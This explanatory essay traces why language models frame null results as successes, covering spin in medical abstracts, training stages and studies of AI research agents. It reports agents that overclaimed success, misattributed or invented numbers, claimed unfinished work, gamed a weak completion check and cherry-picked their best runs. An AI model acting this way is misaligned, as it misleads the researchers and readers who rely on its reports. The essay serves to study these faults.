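# Training Text or Preference Training: Tracing Why Language Models Present Null Results as Successes

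## What is success-framed writing, and what could cause it?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. Researchers use these models to summarise papers and analyse data, and some have built "AI scientist" systems in which models also run the experiments and write them up. A recurring fault in these write-ups is that they present experiments that failed to show anything as successes. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents carry a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Three of the four attempts failed, but the agents kept reporting success, and the one that drafted the papers would call its work "the first ever paper" in a field regardless of the results.

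Two explanations are common. Journals prefer positive results, so a model trained on many journal articles may imitate their style. Or the model may pick up the habit later, when developers train it on the judgments of people who like confident, cheerful answers. The two causes are hard to tell apart because both would produce much the same sentences.

### Null results and spin

An experiment has a null result when its data do not show the effect the researchers set out to detect. In medicine, researchers usually judge this by computing a p-value for the trial's primary outcome. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or more counts as non-significant. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the treatment does nothing, since a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

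Imagine a trial with 200 patients on a new treatment and 200 on a control. In the treatment group 61 improve (30.5%), and in the control group 57 do (28.5%). The difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 4.6 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −7 to +11 and a p-value of about 0.66. If the treatment did nothing at all, chance alone would produce a gap this big, in one direction or the other, in about two trials out of three. A neutral conclusion might read:

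> The trial did not show a benefit. Of 200 treated patients, 61 improved, compared with 57 of 200 controls (difference 2 percentage points, 95% interval −7 to +11, p = 0.66). These data are consistent with either a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

And here is another conclusion from the same figures:

> The treatment was at least as effective as the control, and more patients improved with it (61 versus 57). These encouraging results make it a promising additional option for patients and support a larger trial.

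Both numbers in that second version are right, but "at least as effective" doesn't follow from an interval that extends down to −7, and "encouraging" is based on four patients. A larger trial may well be a good idea, but the reason would be the wide interval. A writer who wanted the result to sound better could have reported a 7% relative increase in improvement, which is also correct arithmetic.

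*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a success-framed abstract from a real breast-cancer trial with 400 patients. The primary outcome was the time until the disease progressed, and the hazard ratio was 0.92, where 1 means no difference (95% interval 0.74 to 1.14, p = 0.43). The abstract's conclusion was nevertheless that treatment A did at least as well as its comparator, "with efficacy end points slightly favoring treatment A", and that it was an additional option for patients. Researchers later rewrote the abstract without spin, and the new conclusion is only that treatment A was not more effective.

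The medical literature calls success-framed writing "spin". Boutron and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, defined it as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive, to highlight that the experimental treatment is beneficial" although the primary outcome shows no significant difference, or to distract the reader from non-significant results. Because the definition covers any motive, it can be applied to a language model without establishing what the model intended. This is also useful for human authors, since spin in scientific papers need not be a conscious decision, whereas in politics it is usually planned. For that reason, van Hoesel, in *A Brief Overview of Spin*, prefers the term "practices" to "strategies".

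*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) defines spin more loosely, as reporting practices that distort interpretation so that readers see the results in a more favourable light. Success framing is similarly broad but also applies outside medicine. It is wording that presents a result as more favourable than the data warrant, even when every number is correct. Spin in the narrower sense is success framing in the report of a trial with a non-significant main outcome. An AI agent that describes a failed training run as a "promising first step" is also using success framing, even without a trial or p-value.

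### Invented numbers and missing results

The idea of success framing goes back to Fletcher and Black, whose definition underlies the classification in *Overinterpretation and misreporting of prognostic factor studies in oncology*. Under that definition, authors shape the impression that results make through their choice of analyses, words and findings, even though each of these may be "legitimate in its own right". Anyone with the data can catch fabrication, such as writing 71 where the data have 61, by checking the numbers, but that check does not catch success framing.

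Leaving results out is harder to separate from framing. The most extreme form is publication bias, where whole studies never appear because their results were unexciting. *Reducing bias and improving transparency in medical research* classes both publication bias and spin as reporting biases. But results can also be left out of a single report, and *Statistical Gems and Cautions From the Statistical Advisory Board* counts reporting only the favourable outcomes as a type of spin. The breast-cancer abstract shows why people disagree about the boundary. It emphasised how long responses lasted, a secondary outcome on which the treatment did significantly better, but gave no figures for deaths or for time to treatment failure, which showed no significant difference. The neutral version of the abstract added figures for both.

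Tracing the source of a model's habit requires separating omission from framing, because a model can omit a result for mundane reasons, such as not having seen it. Trehan and Chopra traced some of their agents' misplaced optimism to an evaluating agent that relied on summary files from an earlier step and did not examine the raw logs. That agent was badly informed, which is a different problem from framing known results as successes. A cleaner test is to give the model all the figures, as in the 61-versus-57 example, and examine how it describes them.

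### How developers make a model

Most of the rival explanations point to a particular stage of training. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the fragment that followed more probable. This produces a base model, which continues documents. If the document is an abstract that has just reported 61 against 57, a base model will continue with the kind of conclusion that usually follows such figures in its training text.

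Supervised fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example conversations, in which a person or another model has written a good answer to an instruction. This turns a model that continues documents into one that responds to requests.

In preference training, raters see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer raters pick. They then adjust the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

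Finally, many developers train models on checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. An automatic check sets the score, and in the simplest version nobody grades the prose. But a flawed answer that passes a weak check still gets full reward, which also reinforces any claim of success in it.

Post-training is all training after pretraining, and a tuned model is one that has had some post-training. Developers mix and repeat these stages, so presenting them as a sequence is a simplification.

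### The rival explanations

One possible cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate published text. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that the scientific record is positively biased and that systems that learn from it "inherit that bias". Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, similarly argues that a literature short of failed experiments gives a model a distorted idea of how often hypotheses survive testing. Journals could contribute by printing null results with spin or by leaving them out. Only spin directly teaches a model to pair null figures with a positive conclusion. Omission would act less directly, by leaving the model few examples of how to write up a null result and making good news the default.

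A model could learn success-framed writing during supervised fine-tuning by imitating example answers. The people who write those answers want to be helpful and readable, and if their summaries of studies are brisk and positive, the model will copy that style without being rewarded for it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, suggest that fine-tuning may also overwrite some of the care a model had learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

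Preference training may also cause success framing by rewarding text that pleases people. Trehan and Chopra believe their agents' overexcitement probably stems from RLHF, which rewards models for being agreeable and so, they think, pushes them towards optimistic readings. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters mark down answers that hedge, and that models learn to sound sure. This is plausible, but neither paper tests it. Trehan and Chopra studied four research attempts, did not compare models at different stages of training, and describe their observations as only qualitative. Elsewhere, they also note that training data lacks records of failed attempts, which is the gap that the imitation account relies on.

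A more boring explanation is that the model does what it has been asked to do. Someone who requests an exciting abstract gets one. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post for users of OpenAI's Codex coding agent, relays two findings on prompts that lean towards confirmation. In one study such a prompt raised Codex's accuracy on findings that do reproduce from 62.1% to 74.1%, but cut its detection of findings that don't from 90% to 60%. In the other, confirmatory framing moved verdicts from 10% support for a hypothesis to 90%, while the statistical analysis stayed the same and the selection of reported results changed. These figures are second-hand, and the larger shift came through omission more than wording. They do suggest that the request can matter a great deal. The request can also be tacit: Trehan and Chopra's pipeline existed to produce a conference submission,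 and authors don't usually submit papers in order to announce that nothing happened. (Their one accepted paper did in fact report a negative result. The humans had gone through the draft with the agent to tone down overoptimistic claims.)

A model might also write this way because it doesn't understand that p = 0.66 is a null result. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between an analyst's ability to find the truth and how much anything other than the evidence influences their conclusions. Lack of ability seems unlikely to be the full explanation. Yun and colleagues asked 22 models whether abstracts contained spin, and average accuracy was 67%, with the best model at 97%. Yet when rating the trials, even the models that scored above 80% were more influenced by spin than human experts were. That experiment tested reading rather than writing, so it is only partial evidence.

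These explanations can combine, and my guess would be the wrong phrase for something the arithmetic makes easy to see. Suppose a model facing the 61-versus-57 figures writes either a neutral conclusion or a spun one. In the idealised version of RLHF, preference training changes the odds like this:

odds of spin after = odds of spin before × exp(Δr / β)

Here Δr is how much higher the reward model scores the spun conclusion, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The exponential factor, called a reward tilt, shifts probability towards whatever scores better. Suppose that before preference training the model spins 20% of the time, a habit it learned from journals, so the odds are 0.25. If the raters' preferences make Δr/β equal to 2, the factor is about 7.4, the odds rise to about 1.85, and the tuned model spins about 65% of the time.

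### Why the finished text cannot settle it

A user who sees only the tuned model can't tell what caused its 65% rate of spin. A model that already spun 65% of the time after pretraining, and whose raters were indifferent to spin, would show the same rate, as would one that learned to spin from its example answers. Collecting more outputs would only measure the rate more precisely.

Changing a finished model's prompt shows how much of the framing depends on the request, and asking the model to interpret the p-value shows whether it understands the result. These experiments can't show how much of the remaining framing comes from each stage of training. Peters and Chin-Yee faced this limit when they compared 4,900 model-written summaries with the original texts. They studied a related fault, drawing conclusions broader than the study supports, and found it in most of the ten models they tested.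 The fault was stable on retesting, which they took as a sign that models may have absorbed it from training text, but a habit learned from raters would be just as stable. In favour of the rater explanation, they noted that ChatGPT-4.5, then a preview release, overgeneralised less than most of the other recent models. That is only one model, and its result could have many explanations. Anthropic's Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, but developers differ in both their pretraining text and their post-training, so that comparison doesn't isolate a cause either.

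The right remedy depends on which stage of training causes the spin. Chauhan makes a similar argument about AI-scientist pipelines: if the distortion enters when a system retrieves papers, the fix is a better corpus, but if it enters when the system writes or when an automated reviewer scores the result, the fix is to change how people evaluate summaries or design benchmarks. (Chauhan's estimate that the steps together amplify the bias 2.18 times comes from assumed multipliers, not measurements.) In the example above, suppose developers add honest reports of null results to the pretraining text and halve the base model's rate of spin, from 20% to 10%. If the reward tilt is unchanged, the tuned model still spins about 45% of the time. Removing the tilt instead would have lowered the tuned model's rate to 20%. If the model had already spun 65% of the time after pretraining and the raters had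 been indifferent to spin, there would be no tilt to remove.

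## How often do language models present null results as successes?

The 20% and 65% rates of spin in that example are hypothetical. To measure a real rate, researchers could repeat the 61-versus-57 test with many null trials and have trained readers count how many of the models' conclusions contain spin. None of the studies below did exactly this. They measured other forms of framing, selection (reporting the best of several results without making that clear), or false numbers, including claims of completed work that the records don't support. A model could do badly on one of these and well on another, so averaging the figures makes no sense. All the studies tested finished models, so their results help show the size of the problem but not its source.

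### Summaries of published studies

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broadly conclusions are framed. They had models summarise 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, plus 100 full-length clinical articles. They then checked whether the findings had been broadened. A summary could do this by dropping the limits on who was studied, moving a result from the past tense into the present, or turning a description into a recommendation. They counted a text as generalised if it contained at least one such claim.

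Journal authors write this way too, so the original abstracts provide the baseline. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first after a simple request for a summary and then after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
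| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in every model tested this way except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds overall (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that this may resemble the way people told not to think of a pink elephant then think of one, but they did not test the idea. Another possible explanation is that the request produced longer summaries, which had more chances to include a broad claim. The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7 (temperature controls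 how random a model's output is).

The table also weakens a comparison used to support the rater explanation. ChatGPT-4.5, the preview release, differed significantly from the original abstracts (p = 0.047) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not (p = 0.064), but their raw rates differ by only one summary. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was also twice that of the originals, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that its summaries were faithful.

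For the full-length articles, the researchers compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models tested (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek combined) as for the experts, with a 95% interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might well have overgeneralised more often.

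This is good evidence that many models overstate how far findings reach, but it is weaker evidence about null results. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as an overgeneralisation because it is broader than the original, but it still reports a null result. Other examples are closer to presenting a result as a success. DeepSeek called a procedure for blocked leg arteries "a safe and effective treatment option" when researchers had concluded that it was safe and could be performed successfully, but that study did not have a null result. The method also treats the original text as the standard, so a model that faithfully repeated a spun conclusion would get a perfect score. The 89% for LLaMA 3.3 therefore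 doesn't measure how often it presents null results as successes.

Yun and colleagues also measured the effect of framing, and their main experiment came closer to the question because all its trials had null primary outcomes. They used 30 cancer trials, each with a spun abstract and a neutral rewrite of nearly the same length, and replaced the treatments' names with generic labels. Each of the 22 models read the abstracts and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when they read the spun version. The gap was 0.71 points for human experts who rated the same pairs in an earlier study, and every model's gap was larger.

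One pair concerned a test added to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix. GPT-4o Mini gave the spun abstract a 7 and the neutral one a 3. The spun abstract highlighted a subgroup of women with mildly abnormal earlier results, in whom the added test raised the detection rate from 11.4% to 14.4%. The neutral abstract gave the figures for all the women, 19.9% against 21.8% (p = 0.143). The two abstracts therefore differ in evidence as well as wording, and a reader who sees only the better-looking figures has some reason to give a higher score. But the experts read the same pairs, so this can't explain why the models' scores changed so much more than theirs between versions. Some of that difference might come from models using more of the 0-to-10 scale than people do.

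The average gap also fell from 3.38 to 1.14 when models had to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. Most of these models could evidently discount spin to some degree, but they didn't do so without being asked to check for it.

The researchers then asked the models to rewrite the abstracts for a fifth-grader, to see whether the spin would survive. Three models rated the summaries for benefit without seeing the abstracts. Summaries of the spun abstracts scored 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher than summaries of the neutral ones, depending on which model rated them. The summaries must therefore have kept some of the spin. The size of the effect is less certain, because the raters are themselves easily swayed by spin and no human readers took part. In a second experiment with 150 abstracts from other fields, the gaps were smaller, between 0.80 and 1.70 points.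 Yun and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions.

These experiments show that models pass on spin that people have written, but leave open whether models add their own. The reported figure is the difference between summaries of spun and neutral abstracts, so it would not change if a model made both equally rosy. Testing for added spin would require counting the spin in the summaries of neutral abstracts alone. Windisch (2026) also applied language models to 250 cancer trials, but to detect spin in conclusions that human authors had published.

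Both summary studies used models from early 2025 or earlier. The evidence on newer models comes from research agents and mostly concerns other faults.

### Research agents' reports of their own work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. One author of each paper proposed a direction that nobody had published on and set out what a successful follow-up would have to establish. The agents received the paper with its code and data, ran their own experiments, and submitted a manuscript with their code and logs. A judge model, GPT-6-Astra, compared each manuscript with these records.

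Of the 135 submissions, 21 passed the integrity check. GPT-6-Astra, which was also one of the agents, wrote 11 of these, GPT-5.6-Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. The other six agents submitted 15 papers each, and none passed. This benchmark mainly measures false numbers and false claims of work. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its own code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed.

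The check is strict, since a submission fails if it fails a single item. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reviewed the judge's verdicts and found that typical failures were near misses. One agent claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repeat runs when it had done nine. Both errors make the work look more thorough, but two examples can't establish a tendency. The pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 as judge, twice as many passed, although the ranking of the groups of developers stayed the same. The finding that 84% of AI-written papers fail an integrity check therefore applies to this benchmark and this judge, and it doesn't mean that 84% are fraudulent.

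The category nearest to success framing is "misleading comparisons or conclusions". The judge flagged it in 21 submissions (16%), none of them from the three agents that passed the integrity check on any paper. The agents had many disappointing results they could have presented as successes, since no submission met the scientist's full conditions and 83 missed the scientific targets. But Lee and colleagues did not report how often a missed target went with a misleading conclusion, and the category also covers unfair comparisons unrelated to null results, so I would treat 16% only as a hint about the order of magnitude.

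Trehan and Chopra's evaluating agent was badly informed because it never looked at the raw logs, and Lee and colleagues found a similar problem. In 58 of the 64 runs whose records they examined, an agent accepted a weak check as proof that it had done the job. For instance, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of its launch script. It then built its completion checker from the same script, so the checker showed 41 out of 41 runs complete despite the four missing experiments.

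Alfaqeeh and colleagues also asked where the false numbers come from. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and found that 211 were reported results rather than settings or other values. They traced 158 of these results to the right source in the agent's files. Of the 53 unsupported results, 47 were in the files but described as something else, and six were missing from the files. After weighting to correct for how they had sampled the numbers, they estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed. One agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, although its files list that score for the baseline. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of several.

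This means that having the data may not be enough to catch a false number. Between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers do occur somewhere in the files, so a search for the reported value would have accepted them. The link with success framing also remains unsettled, because the labels record where each number came from but not whether the error made the agent's method look better. If most of the misattributed numbers improved the results, they would be a form of false good news, but if as many made the results look worse, careless bookkeeping would be enough to explain them. The swap in the example of the baseline's score could make a method look better, but someone would have to count the errors in each direction to settle the question.

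Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is correct and has the right label. Suppose an agent makes 20 runs of a method that is no better than the baseline, and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will average about 1.9 points above the mean. If the agent submits that run and compares it with the baseline's average, it will claim an improvement of nearly two points that is due only to chance, even though the submitted score matches the logs.

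Agents appear to have done something similar in InnovationEval, a 2026 case study by Owen. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents made many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the selection that broke the rules was removed. This is the clearest case here of a near-null result being presented as a success, but the account is second-hand and gives no rate.

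In *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, the judge failed only 5% of the items on selective reporting. The tasks were different, and a reader of full transcripts may notice selection that a judge would miss. Outsiders could not check most AI-scientist systems for selective reporting. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 such systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

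### Agents that dropped their marketable claims

Some agents have done the opposite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting shifts in the data given to a model for tables. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both.

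Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more attractive conclusion. To their surprise, the agents started with marketable claims and "diligently retired them in favor of negative results". The agent studying personas had planned to lead its paper with the positive finding that trained traits carry over to behaviour the training had not covered, but it dropped this claim when an early test came back null. It later tested a rival method with an equal training budget, and the result overturned the paper's new main claim. The agent working on the other question abandoned one hypothesis after another and wrote a negative-results paper. When the researchers repeated that project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it also reported a negative finding. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this in advance, seven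 had expected the agents to cherry-pick.

*Into the Unknown* contains a similar episode. GPT-5.6-Sol recognised that its method had missed its efficiency target and had done worse on all three materials used to test transfer. It made those results the focus of its paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped trying to fix the method, but the agent reported the results honestly.

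The small sample of two papers and five runs, two of them pilots, limits how much this counts against the other evidence. The agents had to submit a paper, so once the positive claims had failed, a negative paper was the only honest option. They could still have kept a positive claim and overstated its support, but they didn't. The setup may have helped them, since other AI systems gave them repeated critical reviews and the lead agent, which was told to double-check its helpers' work, caught five cases of hallucinated or misrepresented results before they reached the final draft.

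The same models did much worse in *Into the Unknown*, where Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers and GPT-5.6-Sol on nine. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Lee and colleagues' judge looked for any mismatch between the paper and the records, while Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made for a better story. An agent that misreports its number of training rounds would fail the first test but could pass the second. I think carelessness is common in these agents' papers, and that deliberately disguising failures is rarer than the benchmark's headline figure suggests.

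The negative papers overstated their null results. The agent on the data-shift project tried six measures based on the model's internal workings, and when none worked, it concluded that no such measure would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent was overclaiming without any good news to report, which would fit a habit of sounding conclusive better than a habit of sounding upbeat. However, David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, complained that it was "dense and heavily hedged", so even the habit of sounding conclusive did not show up consistently across the two papers.

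## What would a model learn about null results by imitating published science?

If models picked up any of these habits from scientific papers, the papers should show them too. People who argue that models learned the habits this way often treat two facts about the literature as one: journals publish few null results, and authors often spin the ones that appear.

The share of null results in a model's training text mainly affects what the model predicts before it has the data, and the wording of those results affects what it writes afterwards. Suppose one set of journals reports positive results in 95% of its papers but words every null result neutrally. A model that imitated these journals perfectly would predict success for almost any experiment that was about to start, but given a table with p = 0.66, it would write a neutral conclusion, because that is what always follows such figures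 in its training text. If a second set of journals published as many null results as positive ones but spun all the null ones, a perfect imitator would make sensible forecasts and then spin every null result it was given.

### How many null results journals publish

*“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) sampled 2,434 papers that reported testing a hypothesis, across 20 disciplines. Of these, 84% reported full or partial support, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. Fanelli's later paper, *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, examined over 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007. According to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, the positive share in that sample rose from 70% to 86%, but the absolute number of negative results did not decline. A model trained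 on this literature would still see plenty of null results, among a growing number of successes.

A high success rate doesn't prove bias, since researchers might be good at choosing hypotheses. Finding missing null results requires a list of all the studies researchers ran, published or not. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) uses such a list, covering 221 studies from TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists after reviewing their proposals. By the researchers' own account, 22% of the studies had null results. Only 20% of these null studies were published, compared with about 60% of those with strong results. Fewer than 10% of the published articles had a null result.

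Most of the missing null results were lost before an editor saw them. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null studies, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to whether they were published. Franco and colleagues also classified emails from 26 researchers who had abandoned null studies. Fifteen thought the results had no chance of publication, and nine had given the write-up a lower priority. A developer couldn't recover these unwritten results by collecting more rejected manuscripts.

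Psychology allows a sharper comparison because some of its journals offer Registered Reports, which reviewers and editors accept or reject before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard papers and 71 Registered Reports. The result was positive in 96% of standard papers but only 44% of Registered Reports.

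Unpublished null results probably can't explain all of this difference. If 44% of the hypotheses tested in standard studies also came out positive, and journals published every positive result, they would have to publish only about one null result in 30 to reach 96%. In the TESS studies, null results were published about a third as often as strong ones. That rate would raise 44% to only about 70%. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the remaining gap. *An Excess of Positive Results* also suggests that standard papers may contain more false positives, which researchers can produce by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

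This second possibility matters because a null result that an author has turned into a positive one looks like any other success in the training text. Two of the TESS researchers whose studies "didn't work out" later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples. Those papers contain positive figures followed by a positive conclusion, so a model trained on them would learn to overestimate how often such hypotheses are right, but it would not learn to present null figures as successes.

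*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these articles, 93% reported outperforming standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. An AI agent imitating this literature might learn to compare its method with a poor alternative. Its write-up could then describe the test accurately even though the test was unfair.

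### The null result gap

Chauhan proposes a single number for how far a literature overstates its success, called the null result gap:

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true or replicate

For psychology this gives 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from a project that tried to replicate 100 psychology studies and succeeded with about 36%. The 0.92 is an assumption, although it is close to Fanelli's 91.5%. Chauhan also puts the gap at about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, and describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

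The psychology figure combines different samples of papers, and a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The gap also combines the two facts about the literature. A paper that plainly reports p = 0.03 and later fails to replicate widens the gap without containing any spin. A null trial also widens it if the result is spun convincingly enough to be taken for a success. A field could therefore have a gap of 0.56 with a lot of spin or none, so the number alone would not predict how a model that imitates its papers would word a null result.

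Chauhan assumes that an AI-scientist system amplifies the gap by a factor of 1.4 in retrieving papers, 1.3 in writing and 1.2 in automated evaluation. Multiplying psychology's gap of 0.56 by all three gives about 1.22. A difference between two proportions can't exceed 1, so Chauhan treats the result as an index. The writing factor draws on Peters and Chin-Yee's results for tuned models, so it can't show how much of the distortion comes from the literature.

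### Do models expect experiments to succeed?

If a model has learned the literature's success rate, it should overestimate the chance of success for experiments whose results it has no access to. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes a test of this but reports no data. Researchers would choose 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, and give several models only the information available when each trial began, such as the drug, the disease and the design. The models would estimate each trial's probability of success, and the researchers would compare the estimates with the outcomes. The paper predicts that models will give systematically higher probabilities of success to trials that failed.

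This test is a good idea, but the model's training data may include the results of completed trials, so the researchers would need trials that reported after that data ended. The proposal's main accuracy measure, AUC-ROC, would also miss the bias. It measures how often a model gives a successful trial a higher forecast than a failed one, so adding 20 percentage points to every forecast would leave it unchanged, as long as none had to be capped at 100%. It would be simpler to compare the average forecast with the actual success rate. If 40% of the trials succeeded and the average forecast was 65%, the forecasts would be too optimistic by 25 points.

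Even a clear result of that kind wouldn't show that the optimism came from journals, because raters might also reward hopeful forecasts. The paper suggests a follow-up in which researchers would measure publication bias separately in several medical subfields, then check whether models make larger errors in the more biased ones. A strong correlation would point towards the literature, because preference training is unlikely to produce optimism that varies between, say, skin disease and heart disease in the same way that publication bias does. The researchers would have to allow for the possibility that some subfields are harder to predict.

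Optimistic forecasts could also affect wording when the data are ambiguous. In the 61-versus-57 trial, suppose the treatment either does nothing or raises the improvement rate by 10 percentage points. The observed difference of 2 points is about four times as likely if the treatment does nothing. Someone who initially expects 44% of such hypotheses to be right, as in the Registered Reports, should now give the treatment about a 16% chance of working. Someone who initially expects 96%, as in the standard papers, should still give it about an 85% chance, and might sincerely call the result "encouraging".

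A perfect imitator would have learned directly what authors write after figures like these, so it would not reason this way. A real model is more likely to rely on its general expectations in fields where it has seen few null results. So the rarity of null results is a more plausible cause of success framing in psychology than in clinical medicine, where null results are fairly common even in leading journals.

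### How authors word null results

In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019) found 229 eligible cardiology trials with a clear primary outcome in six high-impact journals between 2015 and 2017. The primary outcome was non-significant in 93 of them (41%), so a model trained on these journals would have many null results to imitate.

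Two reviewers then read each null report for spin, using Boutron and colleagues' definition. They found it in the conclusions of 45 of the 93 abstracts (48%, 95% interval 38% to 58%). In 17 abstracts, the conclusion focused only on the treatment's effectiveness. Nine claimed that the treatments were equivalent, the same mistake as writing "at least as effective" about the 61-versus-57 trial. Another nine stated that the primary outcome was non-significant but emphasised other, significant results.

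Most of this spin was mild. Khan and colleagues rated spin as high when the conclusion did not acknowledge the non-significant outcome, expressed no uncertainty and did not recommend further trials. Only five of the 93 abstracts (5%) had high spin, while 30 had low spin, meaning that the conclusion included some acknowledgement or hedging.

Psychiatry looks much the same. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison, Roberts and colleagues, 2019) found spin in 57 of 116 abstract conclusions (49%). *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, which covered trials in all areas of medicine, found a somewhat higher rate, 42 of 72 (58%). *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* found a much higher one, 39 of 51 (76%).

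The severity of spin varies even more. In *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, Chiu, Grundy and Bero pooled eight earlier reviews and found high-level spin in the conclusions of 30% of 474 abstracts, compared with the 5% in cardiology. Their definition was a little broader because it also counted recommending the treatment for clinical use, and the cardiology trials came from some of the most selective journals in medicine. If a model's training text came mostly from ordinary journals, it might well contain stronger spin.

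*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers 71 trials in a blood cancer, including trials with positive results. The most common kind of spin was optimistic language about unfavourable results, which occurred in 20 of the trials. Authors often called non-significant findings "encouraging" or wrote of a "trend toward improvement". A model that uses these phrases about a null result could have learned them from oncology papers, without any influence from raters.

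### What a perfect imitator would write

These rates provide a benchmark for base models. A perfect imitator would produce each kind of continuation as often as human authors do. Given the openings of many cardiology abstracts like those in Khan and colleagues' sample, it would spin about 48% of the conclusions just by copying. The hypothetical base model in the earlier example, which spun 20% of the time, would spin conclusions less often than these cardiologists did.

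If a base model matched the benchmark, that would support the explanation that models learn spin from journals, because it would show that pretraining alone can produce a high rate. If the model spun 80% of the conclusions, faithful copying of cardiology abstracts could not explain it. Smaller differences would be hard to interpret because the benchmark comes from only 93 abstracts. If a researcher collected 100 conclusions from the model, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

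The benchmark also depends on the text the model is given. Authors who spin the results section of an abstract usually spin the conclusion too, and this table shows how strong that tendency is in three fields. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Field | Null trials | Spun conclusions, overall | After a results section without spin | After a results section with spin |
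|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 93 | 48% | 29% (16 of 56) | 70% (26 of 37) |
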